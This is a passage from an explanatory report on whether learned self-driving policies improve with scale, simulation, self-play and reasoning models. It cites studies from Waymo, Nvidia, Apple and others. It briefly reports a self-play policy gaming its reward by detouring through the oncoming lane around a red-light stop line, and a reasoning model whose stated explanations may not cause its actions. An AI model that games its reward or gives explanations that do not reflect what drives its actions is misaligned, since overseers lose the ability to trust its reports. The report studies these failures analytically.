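4. Therefore, the range of situations that learned policies can handle will keep growing too.

Developers usually publish a simpler claim, that driving improves with scale. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says developers "can begin to know with certainty" that larger and better datasets and models will perform better. Vanhoucke made the same case in his talk and added that performance improves with the computing power a vehicle uses while driving. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that reasons in text before it plans a path, reports consistent gains as the model grows from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim, since Waymo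 owns a very large collection of driving data and Nvidia sells the chips. *Alpamayo-R1* also describes end-to-end policies trained by imitation as still "brittle" in rare dangerous situations, despite years of growth in models and datasets.

A finite table could in principle list the right action for every camera image, but this proves little, because nobody could build the table or fill it in. Even a small image of 734 by 270 pixels has about 595,000 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 1.4 million digits. For a learned policy to be safe, the mapping from images to right actions must be simple enough for a network to represent and for training to find. The input must also contain the relevant information. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the image is the same as if the child were not there, so no network can tell the two cases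 apart, and the best it can do is slow down in both.

### How Waymo measured the effect of scale

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions of their motion-prediction model, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. They measured each version's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move that a road user actually made. The loss would be 0.69 if a model gave every actual move a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gave each a probability of one quarter.

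Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the size of the model and the number of examples the model processes, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger model can process fewer examples. The researchers set seven budgets, the largest somewhat more than 100 times the smallest. At each budget, they trained models of several sizes and plotted the loss against size. The points formed a U-shaped curve because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest processed too few examples. The bottom of the curve gave the best model size for that budget.

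Comparing the seven budgets then showed how the best number of parameters, N, and the best number of examples, D, grow with compute:

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 4.3 times as many parameters (10^0.63) and 2.8 times as many examples (10^0.44). With a thousand times the compute, the multiples are about 78 and 21. The exponents have error margins of 0.08 and 0.06, so the multiples for ten times the compute could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5.1 for parameters and 2.4 to 3.2 for examples.

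Following this curve therefore takes more driving data as well as more chips. Repeating old recordings may sometimes help. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that repeated recordings worked as well as fresh ones for training models that generate driving video, and attributes this to the new random noise that training adds to the video on every pass. Waymo's model has fixed targets, so it might not benefit in the same way.

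With the same amount of training compute, the best size for Waymo's driving model was about 50 times smaller than for a language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge than language, and that models need many examples to learn uncommon manoeuvres because most recorded driving is uneventful. A smaller model is convenient for a car, which has to run it quickly.

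### Why the curve flattens

The loss at the best model size fell as the budget grew. Under a pure power law, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by the same proportion, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Waymo's points bend away from a straight line, and the researchers obtained a much better fit by adding a constant:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as compute grows and the loss approaches L_∞. They describe the loss of a particular model in a similar way:

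$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A larger model reduces the middle term and more data reduce the last one, but E remains however large both become.

Suppose the floor is 1.0, the current loss is 1.4, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor. Three such increases lower the loss to 1.2, then 1.1, then 1.05. The first cuts it by 14 per cent and the third by less than 5 per cent, though the third takes a hundred times as much compute as the first.

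The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are. If two drivers face the same gap in traffic, one may go and the other may wait, and no model can predict with certainty what a given driver will do. Such a floor need not prevent safe driving, because a careful driver allows for both possibilities.

Baniodeh and colleagues think most of the floor more likely comes from their data and inputs. The dataset was limited in size and contained many near-duplicates, because they cut each 30-second recording into about nine overlapping examples. The model also received only a basic description of the scene, without camera images. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, more compute will not help a model whose input leaves out the officer's hand, but richer input might.

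A range of little more than two orders of magnitude is also narrow for locating a floor or predicting what happens far beyond that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that similar relationships for other AI systems have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but still calls them empirical regularities that may break down at larger scales. Shorter extrapolations can work well. In the video study, a fit to smaller models predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than any of them to within 3.6 per cent. However, a model's loss does not show how safely a car would drive.

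### From better predictions to better driving

Baniodeh and colleagues tested each model's driving in 30-second simulated scenes, after briefly retraining it to plan for the automated vehicle alone, with a route to follow. The model generated 128 possible paths, and software picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress along the route. The vehicle followed that path for a tenth of a second, and then the process repeated. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some could react to the vehicle.

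The number of failed scenes fell as training compute grew, again along a curve with a constant term. Earlier researchers had often found that policies with better open-loop scores did not drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared policies with different designs, while their own used one simple design at different scales. Their result is therefore good evidence that scale itself improved driving in these simulations.

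The published curve is weaker evidence about safety, because it combines three kinds of failure. A scene counts as a failure if the vehicle causes a collision, makes much more progress than the human driver did, or makes much less. Suppose a small model fails 100 scenes, 45 for going too far, 45 for not going far enough and 10 for collisions. If a larger model fails 30, 30 and 10, its total failures have fallen by 30 per cent, but it causes just as many collisions.

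Progress and safety can also change in opposite directions. *DriveFoundry* (2026) reports that, in tests of driving models in 1,607 simulated scenes, the configuration with nine billion parameters had a lower observed safety risk but slightly lower progress and overall scores.

Waymo selected its test scenes for interest and variety, not for being different in kind from the training data. This probably made them harder than ordinary driving, but a difficult merge can still be a familiar one. Average loss also reveals almost nothing about performance in rare situations, because they affect it as little as they affect an average crash rate. A scaling curve would look the same whether or not larger models had learned to handle unsigned roadworks.

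The researchers are more cautious than the company was in its announcement. They write that they tested too small a range of computing power to establish whether the driving results follow a power law, and that a different curve fits some of their measures of prediction error better than a power law.

### Sampling more possible futures

A developer can also use more compute for each decision. Baniodeh and colleagues had three models of different sizes each generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for the same scene, then grouped these into six representative paths for each road user. When the models generated more futures, the six paths came closer to what had happened and covered a wider range of manoeuvres.

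If a model gives a sudden U-turn a 1 per cent chance, eight sampled futures have only an 8 per cent chance of including one. The chance rises to 72 per cent with 128 samples and to almost 100 per cent with 1,024. A small model can therefore compete with a larger one by generating more samples.

Drawing more samples from a model eventually stops helping. Suppose each sample from a large model takes four times as much compute as one from a small model, so that the same compute produces 64 samples from the small model or 16 from the large one. When compute is limited, the small model may do better because it can generate more possible futures. With more compute, most of its extra samples repeat futures it has already produced, so the large model's better predictions matter more and it becomes the better use of inference compute. Each of the three models in the study was the best choice over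 some range of inference compute.

These tests measured prediction, and the distance measures used only the path, out of six, that turned out closest to the recording. A car has to choose a path before it knows which prediction is right, and more samples do not necessarily improve that choice. The rule in Waymo's driving simulation favours the path most like the others. If a model wrongly gives a 70 per cent chance to swerving around a fully blocked road, drawing more samples will make that rule select the swerve more often.

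Sampling is also unlikely to produce a manoeuvre that the model gives a very low probability. If the right manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, 1,024 samples have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

### Results from other developers

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to four million recorded demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours of driving. Several of them work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their policy takes camera images and lidar data, and they measured how far its planned path was from the human driver's. If X is the number of demonstrations and Y the error on a normalised scale, their fit is

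$$Y=0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

Ten times as much data cuts the error by about 35 per cent, and halving it takes about 40 times as much.

When the policy drove in 100 reconstructed scenes, the gains were less regular. Its safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Its score for obeying traffic rules rose unsteadily. Zheng and colleagues found a power law only in the open-loop test, although Baniodeh and colleagues' summary of the study suggests one in both kinds of test.

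An Nvidia study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found an even sharper difference. The researchers trained a simple camera-based policy on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Its open-loop error kept falling as they added data, but more and more slowly. They estimated that, beyond 8,192 hours, reducing the error by 1 per cent would take another 4,000 hours, and reducing it by 5 per cent would take another 273,000. Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7 per cent. Such forecasts had also been optimistic. Using a fit to the smaller datasets, they predicted that the policy would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

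Some of this slowdown came from the size of the network. With about 3,000 hours, a network of 31.5 million parameters matched what one of 18.4 million had achieved with 8,192 hours. This supports the compute argument, and it means that a flattening curve for one network does not show the limit for all networks.

In closed-loop tests, however, the improvement stopped at 256 hours of training data. The researchers used two simulated motorway scenes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane, and the policies drove about a kilometre on average before leaving the road. Enlarging the planning part of the smaller network did not help. The simulated images may have looked too different from the real training images, but adjusting the training images to reduce the difference did not help either. Naumann and colleagues think compounding error is part of the cause.

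These two studies weaken Waymo's explanation for the earlier disagreements, because each kept much the same design while adding data and still found that driving eventually improved less than prediction did. The disagreements could also have arisen because Waymo increased model size and data together, or because its models received a tidied description of the scene instead of camera images.

How a policy represents its choices may also matter. Suppose half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs one path and minimises its average error may learn to steer between the two, into the obstacle. A diffusion planner avoids this by starting from random noise and turning it step by step into one plausible path, so it can go left on one attempt and right on another. Waymo's model also generates separate possible paths.

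Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, compared a single-path planner with a diffusion planner in the CARLA simulator. They trained both on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before. The single-path planner was slightly better on small datasets, but its progress slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner's success rate kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling, up to the largest dataset. With the extra data, their policy BevAD learned to move aside for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

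So closed-loop performance can keep improving past the point where gains slowed for Naumann's and Zheng's policies. But BevAD's gains from extra data were all measured on the same benchmark of familiar scenarios. On the altered routes of Fail2Drive, its success rate was still 17.6 per cent lower than on the familiar ones.

The best balance between model size and data varies from task to task. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of networks that detect objects around the car, found that more compute improved results, but it did not find the strong, regular scaling laws known from language models. For a fixed amount of compute, training a smaller model on more data worked better than training a larger model on less.

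### New scenarios and new cities

Zheng and colleagues tested whether more training data helps a policy handle types of situation that are missing from that data. They sorted their recordings into 23 types of situation and removed two, steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to make a turn. They then trained policies on 50,000, 700,000 and two million demonstrations of the other 21 types.

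With the smallest dataset, the policy made much larger errors on the missing types than on similar types that were in training. The difference shrank quickly as the dataset grew, and the policy eventually did better on the highway obstacles than on some of the similar types. The researchers' explanation is that the policy had seen fast driving and, separately, cars edging around obstacles at low speed, and with enough data it could combine the two skills.

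This is the most direct support here for the idea that scale extends the range of situations a policy can handle. However, it covers only two missing types of situation, and the numerical results are open-loop. Both types also combine familiar actions, whereas a fully blocked road may require a new one.

Choosing the right data can be far more efficient than collecting more of everything. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues kept the dataset at two million demonstrations but increased the number that showed a car joining a main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569. The average error in that situation fell by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593. According to their general scaling law, cutting the overall error by a quarter would take about seven million more demonstrations, whereas this experiment used fewer than 2,000 extra examples of one situation. The comparison is rough, because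 the general law describes the average error across all types of situation. Developers also have to know which situation needs more examples.

Moving to another city changes many things at once. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), experiments in *RoCA* (2025) showed that end-to-end planners make substantially larger path errors and collide substantially more often in a new city if they get no further training. The 2026 paper says that Wayve's large models can transfer to cities similar enough to those in training, but that cities with clearly different traffic patterns still require local demonstrations. If so, Wayve's long list of cities partly reflects how similar those cities are.

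Extra data can make such transfers easier even if it contains no driving instructions. *GeoWAM* (2026) describes a planner that learned to drive from one dataset and was then tested on another, nuScenes, without training on its recorded paths. Pretraining on additional image sequences, to learn how the shape of a scene changes, reduced the planner's average path error from 1.28 to 0.89 metres and its collision rate from 0.24 to 0.12 per cent. But both datasets include driving in Boston and Singapore, so this was not a clean test of driving in new cities.

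### What a larger network learns

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, and more parameters usually increase it. The function it learns depends on its training data and its objective, the quantity that training optimizes. If the recordings fit both the sign rule and the cone rule for closed lanes, extra parameters provide no information about which rule will work when the sign is missing.

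More detail can even make it easier to learn the wrong rule. Holtz and colleagues' planner originally received a map-like grid of its surroundings, divided into 10,000 cells. When they cut off the sides and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 57 per cent. With the full grid, the planner had often relied on distant places that were hidden or irrelevant, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. Its average path error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so an open-loop test would not have revealed the problem.

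Compressing the grid further, to 240 cells, reduced the success rate to 41 per cent, presumably because it removed details the planner needed. A larger dataset did not remove every shortcut. The best version of BevAD ran red lights in 19 per cent of its unsuccessful drives. In one case it did so after pedestrians had finished crossing, which the researchers think may be a sign of causal confusion.

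The training objective matters because a network can improve at its task without becoming safer. Zheng and colleagues' policy learned to match recorded paths, and its objective did not directly penalise breaking traffic rules. They think this helps explain why its rule score rose unsteadily. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) adds world modelling, in which the network also learns to predict how the scene will develop, and argues that this increases the benefit of more data. Predicting a scene requires a network to learn about much more than the car's own next move, although it may still learn nothing about events missing from the recordings.

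With more compute, a developer can train on more recordings, simulate more dangerous situations, or start from a model that has already learned from text and images. A larger network may also learn more from the same recordings, as Nvidia's did. In each case compute helps through what the network learns, so a developer cannot work out from the compute budget alone which new situations a policy will handle.

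### Limits inside the vehicle

Training a network in a data centre can take weeks, but in a moving car the network has only a fraction of a second to make a decision. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds between input and plan in road tests. In that time, a car travels about 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 2.8 metres at 100 km/h. If the network took ten times as long, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 28 metres before it could respond to what its sensors had detected.

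Some research planners are far too slow for real-time driving. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) compares planners that predict how a scene will change under many possible paths. Two of these planners needed about 92 and 101 seconds for a single scene on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. At 50 km/h, a car would travel more than a kilometre in 92 seconds. The paper's own planner achieved comparable quality about 100 times faster, which is still roughly a second per scene.

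In models that reason in text, writing out the reasoning can take up most of the running time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck in Nvidia's model. The paper then describes a redesign that reasons only once for each decision, and reports that generating the path by diffusion was the main remaining bottleneck.

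The onboard computer also uses power and produces heat. As a rough example, an electric car averaging 30 km/h in the city might use about five kilowatt-hours in an hour of driving. A computer that draws one kilowatt would add about a fifth to that. A developer could install more chips, but would have to pay for them in every car and find a way to cool them.

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest matching compute to the difficulty of the scene. A car could generate a few possible futures on an empty road and many more at a crowded junction, or use a network designed to run at several sizes. This would save time and energy in easy scenes, but the car would have to recognise which scenes are hard. A policy that mistakes unusual roadworks for an open lane might give them very little compute.

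They also suggest training a small model for longer than would be best if only training compute mattered. The extra training takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once, while a smaller model saves compute on every decision in every car.

In distillation, a large "teacher" model processes scenes in a data centre, and developers train a small "student" model to reproduce its outputs. The teacher can spend several minutes on a scene because it isn't controlling a car in real time. *Alpamayo-R1* cites earlier projects that used distillation to pass knowledge from large vision-language models to faster planners, and to teach lightweight models to reason.

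A student can outperform a model of the same size that learned only from human drivers, because the teacher can label many more scenes and give more information about each one. But the student learns only from the scenes its developers choose. If those scenes don't include a flooded underpass, the student might drive into one where the teacher would correctly choose to stop, even if the two models agree on every training scene. The car runs only the student, so the teacher would not be there to correct the mistake.

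## Can simulation, self-play and reasoning models replace missing experience?

When no test car has recorded a situation, such as a flooded underpass, developers need another way to prepare a policy for it. They can let copies of the policy drive among each other in a simulator and learn by trial and error. They can generate sensor data for the situation. Or they can start from a model that has learned about the world from text and images, and train it to reason about a scene before it acts.

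### How self-play works

In self-play, one policy controls all the vehicles in a simulated town. Each vehicle receives a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing or breaking rules, and the policy learns from all the vehicles' experience. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, without anyone having to write the difficult situations by hand.

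If every copy behaved in the same way, the policy would learn to deal only with itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, therefore gave each road user different priorities. If r_j measures one aspect of driving, such as collisions or progress, and c_ij is the weight that road user i gives it, then the reward is

$$R_i=\sum_j c_{ij}\,r_j$$

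The weights are random, and each road user has access only to its own. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a later project at the University of Tartu in Estonia, shows how different these drivers can be. In its simulator, a driver earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses c(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where each driver's c is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver loses 2 in a crash if its c is 1, but only 0.2 if its c is 0.1. The second driver gains more than it loses by hitting a car if that is the only way to reach the waypoint. The other drivers share the road with it without knowing its priorities.

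Cusumano-Towner's team at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow that represents traffic as boxes and lines instead of images, so it can run 360,000 times faster than real time. In one training run, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. That is about five times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a person at the wheel. The researchers estimate that the simulation costs under $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run would cost less than $8,000.

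Most of that driving was uneventful, so the software discarded up to 80 per cent of the examples. It dropped those in which an action turned out about as well as the network had predicted. This is a practical answer to the curse of rarity, because it concentrates training on the examples from which the network can still learn.

### What self-play has achieved

The Gigaflow policy, trained without human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The last two start from scenes that real cars recorded. In 44,097 Waymax scenes the policy had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In most of the others, another simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

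The policy also learned to deal with road closures. In one test, closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and every vehicle got through reliably only towards the end of the 1.6 billion kilometres of training. This supports the view that more compute lets a policy handle more complex situations. But Gigaflow represents fixed obstacles as parked vehicles, so the policy never had to work out from cones or signs that a lane was closed, which Waymo's cars failed to do.

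The benchmark situations are also less novel than they might seem. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from real traffic, but they last between 8 and 14 seconds, and a simple rule-based model controls the surrounding cars.

The researchers also ran the policy for long periods in their own simulator, where it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. However, every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, with its priorities set to favour safety, and the researchers had reduced the random errors in how the vehicles moved.

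In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used self-play on road layouts and starting positions from Waymo's open dataset. They trained a tiny network of about 50,000 parameters for one day on a single chip. In 10,000 scenes held out of training, 99.81 per cent of the vehicles reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. The results on the training scenes were almost identical.

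These averages include cars that started next to their goals and barely had to move. Without those cars, the collision rate was 0.5 per cent. Each scene lasted nine seconds, so this is about one collision per half hour of driving. The scenes also had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

To test the policy in less familiar situations, the researchers took 13 scenes that it had handled perfectly and moved the goals behind the vehicles. The share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, and 10 per cent collided. Fewer than 2 per cent of the vehicles in the training data had made a U-turn or reversed, and most of those that reversed were leaving a parking space.

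After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, every vehicle reached its goal. Self-play can therefore repair a known weakness quickly, but testing the policy on the same scenes does not show that it can turn round elsewhere. Gigaflow's vehicles did learn to make three-point turns and circle the block, probably because their goals could be anywhere on the map. A self-play policy can learn actions that no human demonstrated if its tasks in the simulator call for them.

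### When the other drivers change

A policy may also learn to rely on how its own copies drive. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play, then tested them among other kinds of simulated driver. A policy with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among its own copies, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed a standard rule-based model. The gap did not close over 100 billion steps of training.

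One policy was tested in difficult scenes and given a combined score out of 100 for safety, progress and smoothness. It scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based cars and 38.8 among replayed recordings of human drivers. The replayed cars cannot react, so they are harder to drive among than real people. Even so, the results suggest that a very low collision rate in self-play is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in any other kind of traffic.

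These policies were trained with fixed rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random priorities with narrowing the gap, though this approach requires a huge amount of training and a well-chosen range of priorities. Variety within self-play also does not guarantee that the simulated drivers resemble people. If all the copies of a policy learn that the second car to reach a junction goes first, they will never hit each other, but they will hit human drivers who follow the opposite rule.

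*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the policy for driving in ways that a separate model, trained on human driving, rates as likely. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also use human driving data, but only a small amount. Using human data makes the policy more predictable to other drivers, but it may discourage unusual manoeuvres in the rare situations that require them.

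### From the simulator to the road

Sisask and colleagues used self-play on a detailed map of Tartu to train driving policies intended for a real vehicle in the city. On one CARLA benchmark, their best policy had a driving score of 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, were trained on far less driving and, unlike Gigaflow, were not trained on CARLA's maps. One of their two policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so collisions were not the main reason for the low score.

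Some of the failures came from the rewards. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations examined. Most of the rest arose because CARLA and the training simulator defined the offence differently. More training would not fix either problem, because the policy was already doing what its reward encouraged.

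Small differences in how a car responds to its controls can also make a policy fail. During training, Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without giving the policy the changed values. Their policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA. The technique, called domain randomisation, trains a policy on many slightly different cars, so a new car is more likely to fall within the range the policy can handle.

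A larger problem is that real cars receive camera images rather than lists of boxes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, dealt with this in stages. They first trained a small teacher model by self-play on boxes and lines. Then they trained a larger student model to copy the teacher from simple computer-drawn images of the same world, and let the student control all the vehicles so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, they paired real photographs with drawings of the same scenes and used the pairs to retrain the student's vision, leaving its planning unchanged.

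In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings, the student scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same network trained to copy human drivers. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the student did worse (21.6 against 32.5). The researchers found that the copying policy drove fast and often escaped the aggressive cars, whereas the student gave way and got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the student's collisions happened at 1.95 metres per second on average, against 5.27 for the copying policy.

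*DriveZero* (2026) reports that DriveRL, a policy trained by self-play without human demonstrations, has driven a small fleet of vehicles on real roads, including on a crowded city street. Other software detects road users and supplies the map and route, and the developers added real perception errors to the training data to prepare the policy for them. The demonstration shows that transfer to a real car is possible, but measuring how often such a car fails would take many more miles of driving. Five months earlier, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) had described the use of simulation-trained policies on real roads as limited.

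Self-play is best suited to preparing a policy for unfamiliar behaviour by other road users, and it can also help with new road layouts and recovery from the policy's own errors. It does little to prepare the policy for things that look unfamiliar. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator, which models objects as boxes, cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. A mattress on the road would appear as an ordinary box or not at all.

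### Generating events that no car has recorded

A learned simulator, or world model, can fill in what the boxes leave out. It predicts what a car's sensors would record next, based on their recordings so far and the car's actions. The driving policy responds to the predicted images, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

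Developers can also use simulation to explore what would have happened if a car had acted differently. Older simulators reconstruct a recorded drive, and the image becomes distorted if the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Nvidia's generative simulator, OmniDreams, can produce the view after a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight on.

These systems mainly address changes in appearance and layout. They can also produce situations, such as a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, that require a new action. Developers still have to decide the right action or write a reward that favours it.

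### Can a simulator be right about events it never saw?

A simulator trained only on ordinary driving would have little basis for predicting how an elephant would look or behave, which is partly why Waymo starts with general video. Videos show what elephants look like and how they walk, but are less likely to show how one reacts to an approaching car. Ordinary video also contains no lidar data, so the model has to infer what the laser would measure. In a flood, the water's depth may matter most, and the surface can hide it.

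Small errors in a simulator can matter a great deal when crashes are rare. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's probability for any possible next event is within ε of the true probability. If the same policy starts from the same situation in both worlds, then over T steps

$$|P_{\text{sim}}(\text{crash})-P_{\text{real}}(\text{crash})|\;\le\;T\varepsilon$$

The chance that the simulator makes an error within T steps is at most Tε, the same bound as for a cloned policy's first mistake. Until that error, the simulated and real worlds can stay identical. At ten steps a second, a ten-second encounter has 100 steps, so if ε is 0.0001, the simulated crash probability could be wrong by up to one percentage point. A policy that seems to crash in one encounter out of 10,000 might actually crash in about one out of 100.

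This is a worst case, and many errors, such as a slightly wrong shade of grass, have no effect on safety. But to estimate ε, engineers need to compare the simulation with real recordings, and they have many recordings of ordinary traffic and very few of tornadoes.

Comparisons with real outcomes have found errors even in simulations of ordinary traffic. Waymo runs a public contest for models that simulate how road users behave. People in its recordings rarely or never crash or leave the road, but according to Cornelisse and colleagues, the two best entries in 2024 simulated collisions in 5 to 6 per cent of scenes and vehicles leaving the road in 6 to 12 per cent. Distelzweig and colleagues report that, on a version of the contest's realism score, real human driving scored 0.80, a leading model trained on human data 0.74, and their own self-play policy 0.64. These results concern models of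 traffic, not Waymo's World Model, but they show that a simulation can look realistic on most measures and still greatly exaggerate how often people crash.

Errors in a generated world are easier to miss when a policy succeeds than when it fails. If the policy hits a simulated elephant, engineers can inspect the scene and judge whether the simulator or the policy was at fault. They are less likely to inspect a scene in which the policy avoids the elephant, though it may have succeeded only because the animal moved unrealistically. Generated worlds are therefore more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for proving that it has none.

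The ability to simulate an event also does not ensure that the cars will handle it. Waymo published its simulated flood in the same year as its recall over flooded roads. The simulated flood was in a residential dead end, whereas the recall concerned faster roads. A simulator helps only if someone thinks to generate the right kind of flood and scores the driving correctly. In August, Waymo wrote that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because they reveal new situations that people and simulations might smooth over.

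### Models that reason before they act

General knowledge can also be built into the policy itself. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both words and driving actions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 combines images from several cameras with the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for its next decision, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. If this works well, the model can combine familiar ideas in a situation it has never seen, for example by recognising a parade and concluding that it should wait.

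To train Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia had to create suitable explanations of driving decisions. According to the paper *Alpamayo-R1*, explanations in earlier datasets were often too vague to be useful, such as advice to be cautious, or cited irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some referred to events later in the video, which a driver could not have known about. Nvidia used people and automatic labelling to write explanations that connect a specific decision to something already visible. It trained the model to imitate these, then used reinforcement learning, with a larger reasoning model grading its explanations.

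Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a model that only plans a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These are Nvidia's own figures, and a difficult case is not necessarily a new kind of situation. Some of the gain could come from the labels, which mark what matters in each training scene, rather than from writing out reasons while driving.

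Reasoning also takes time. Nvidia's model produces a plan and its reasoning text in 99 milliseconds, which limits how long the text can be. Waymo leaves real-time control to a faster network, so its slower vision-language model can help with a police officer who is visible from far away, but may respond too late to a child who runs into the road. Another model, AdaThinkDrive, saves time by writing out its reasoning only when a scene seems to need it.

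Language models are most promising when the difficulty is understanding the situation. They help less when a policy does not detect an object or has no time to reason about it. Pretraining on language also does not guarantee transfer, as SimLingo's results on Fail2Drive showed.

### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

Alpamayo-R1 generates its reason first and its path second. The probability of producing a particular pair is

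$$p(\text{reason},\text{path}\mid\text{scene})=p(\text{reason}\mid\text{scene})\;p(\text{path}\mid\text{scene},\text{reason})$$

The scene appears in both factors, so the path can depend directly on the images. In the extreme case, the path could be unaffected by the model's reason. The reason and the path might still agree every time, because both depend on the scene.

Suppose a model has learned to brake for large orange shapes, and also to write "stopping for the road worker" when it sees a person in an orange jacket. At ordinary roadworks, the explanation matches the action. If the worker then waves the car through, the text may correctly change to "proceeding" while the car stays stopped because the jacket is still orange.

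Nvidia rewarded its model for consistency between its reasons and its actions, and reports that consistency improved by 37 per cent. The model could have achieved this by changing its path to follow the reason, or by changing the reason to describe the path it was going to take anyway. The reason causes the driving only in the first case, but the consistency score would rise in both. In the CausalDriveBench tests, good reasoning was not associated with good driving.

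A more direct test is to change the text of the explanation and keep the images the same. Engineers could replace "stop, the worker is holding up a hand" with "proceed, the worker is waving" and see whether the planned path changes. They could also keep the text fixed and change the worker's gesture. If the path responds only to the images, the explanation is not a reliable guide to what the car will do in a new situation.

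A path that always followed the text would also be dangerous, because a policy that completely trusted commentary like SimLingo's would brake or swerve for cars and cyclists that did not exist. A safe model has to let correct reasoning influence the path and use sensor data to override reasoning that is wrong.

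## Can a vehicle recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely?

A driving policy does not have to handle every situation if the vehicle can recognise those the policy cannot handle and do something safe instead. Similarly, a human driver need not be good at driving in thick fog if they notice how little they can see and pull over. A vehicle needs a detector, which estimates whether the policy can handle the current situation, and a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person for help. The detector can miss a dangerous situation or raise a false alarm, and the fallback can itself create danger.

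### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity

A single network's confidence is a poor guide to whether a situation is familiar. If half of all drivers take a certain gap in traffic and half wait, a well-trained network will give each choice a probability of about 50 per cent, however many such gaps were in its training data. A network can also be unjustifiably confident in a scene unlike anything in its training data.

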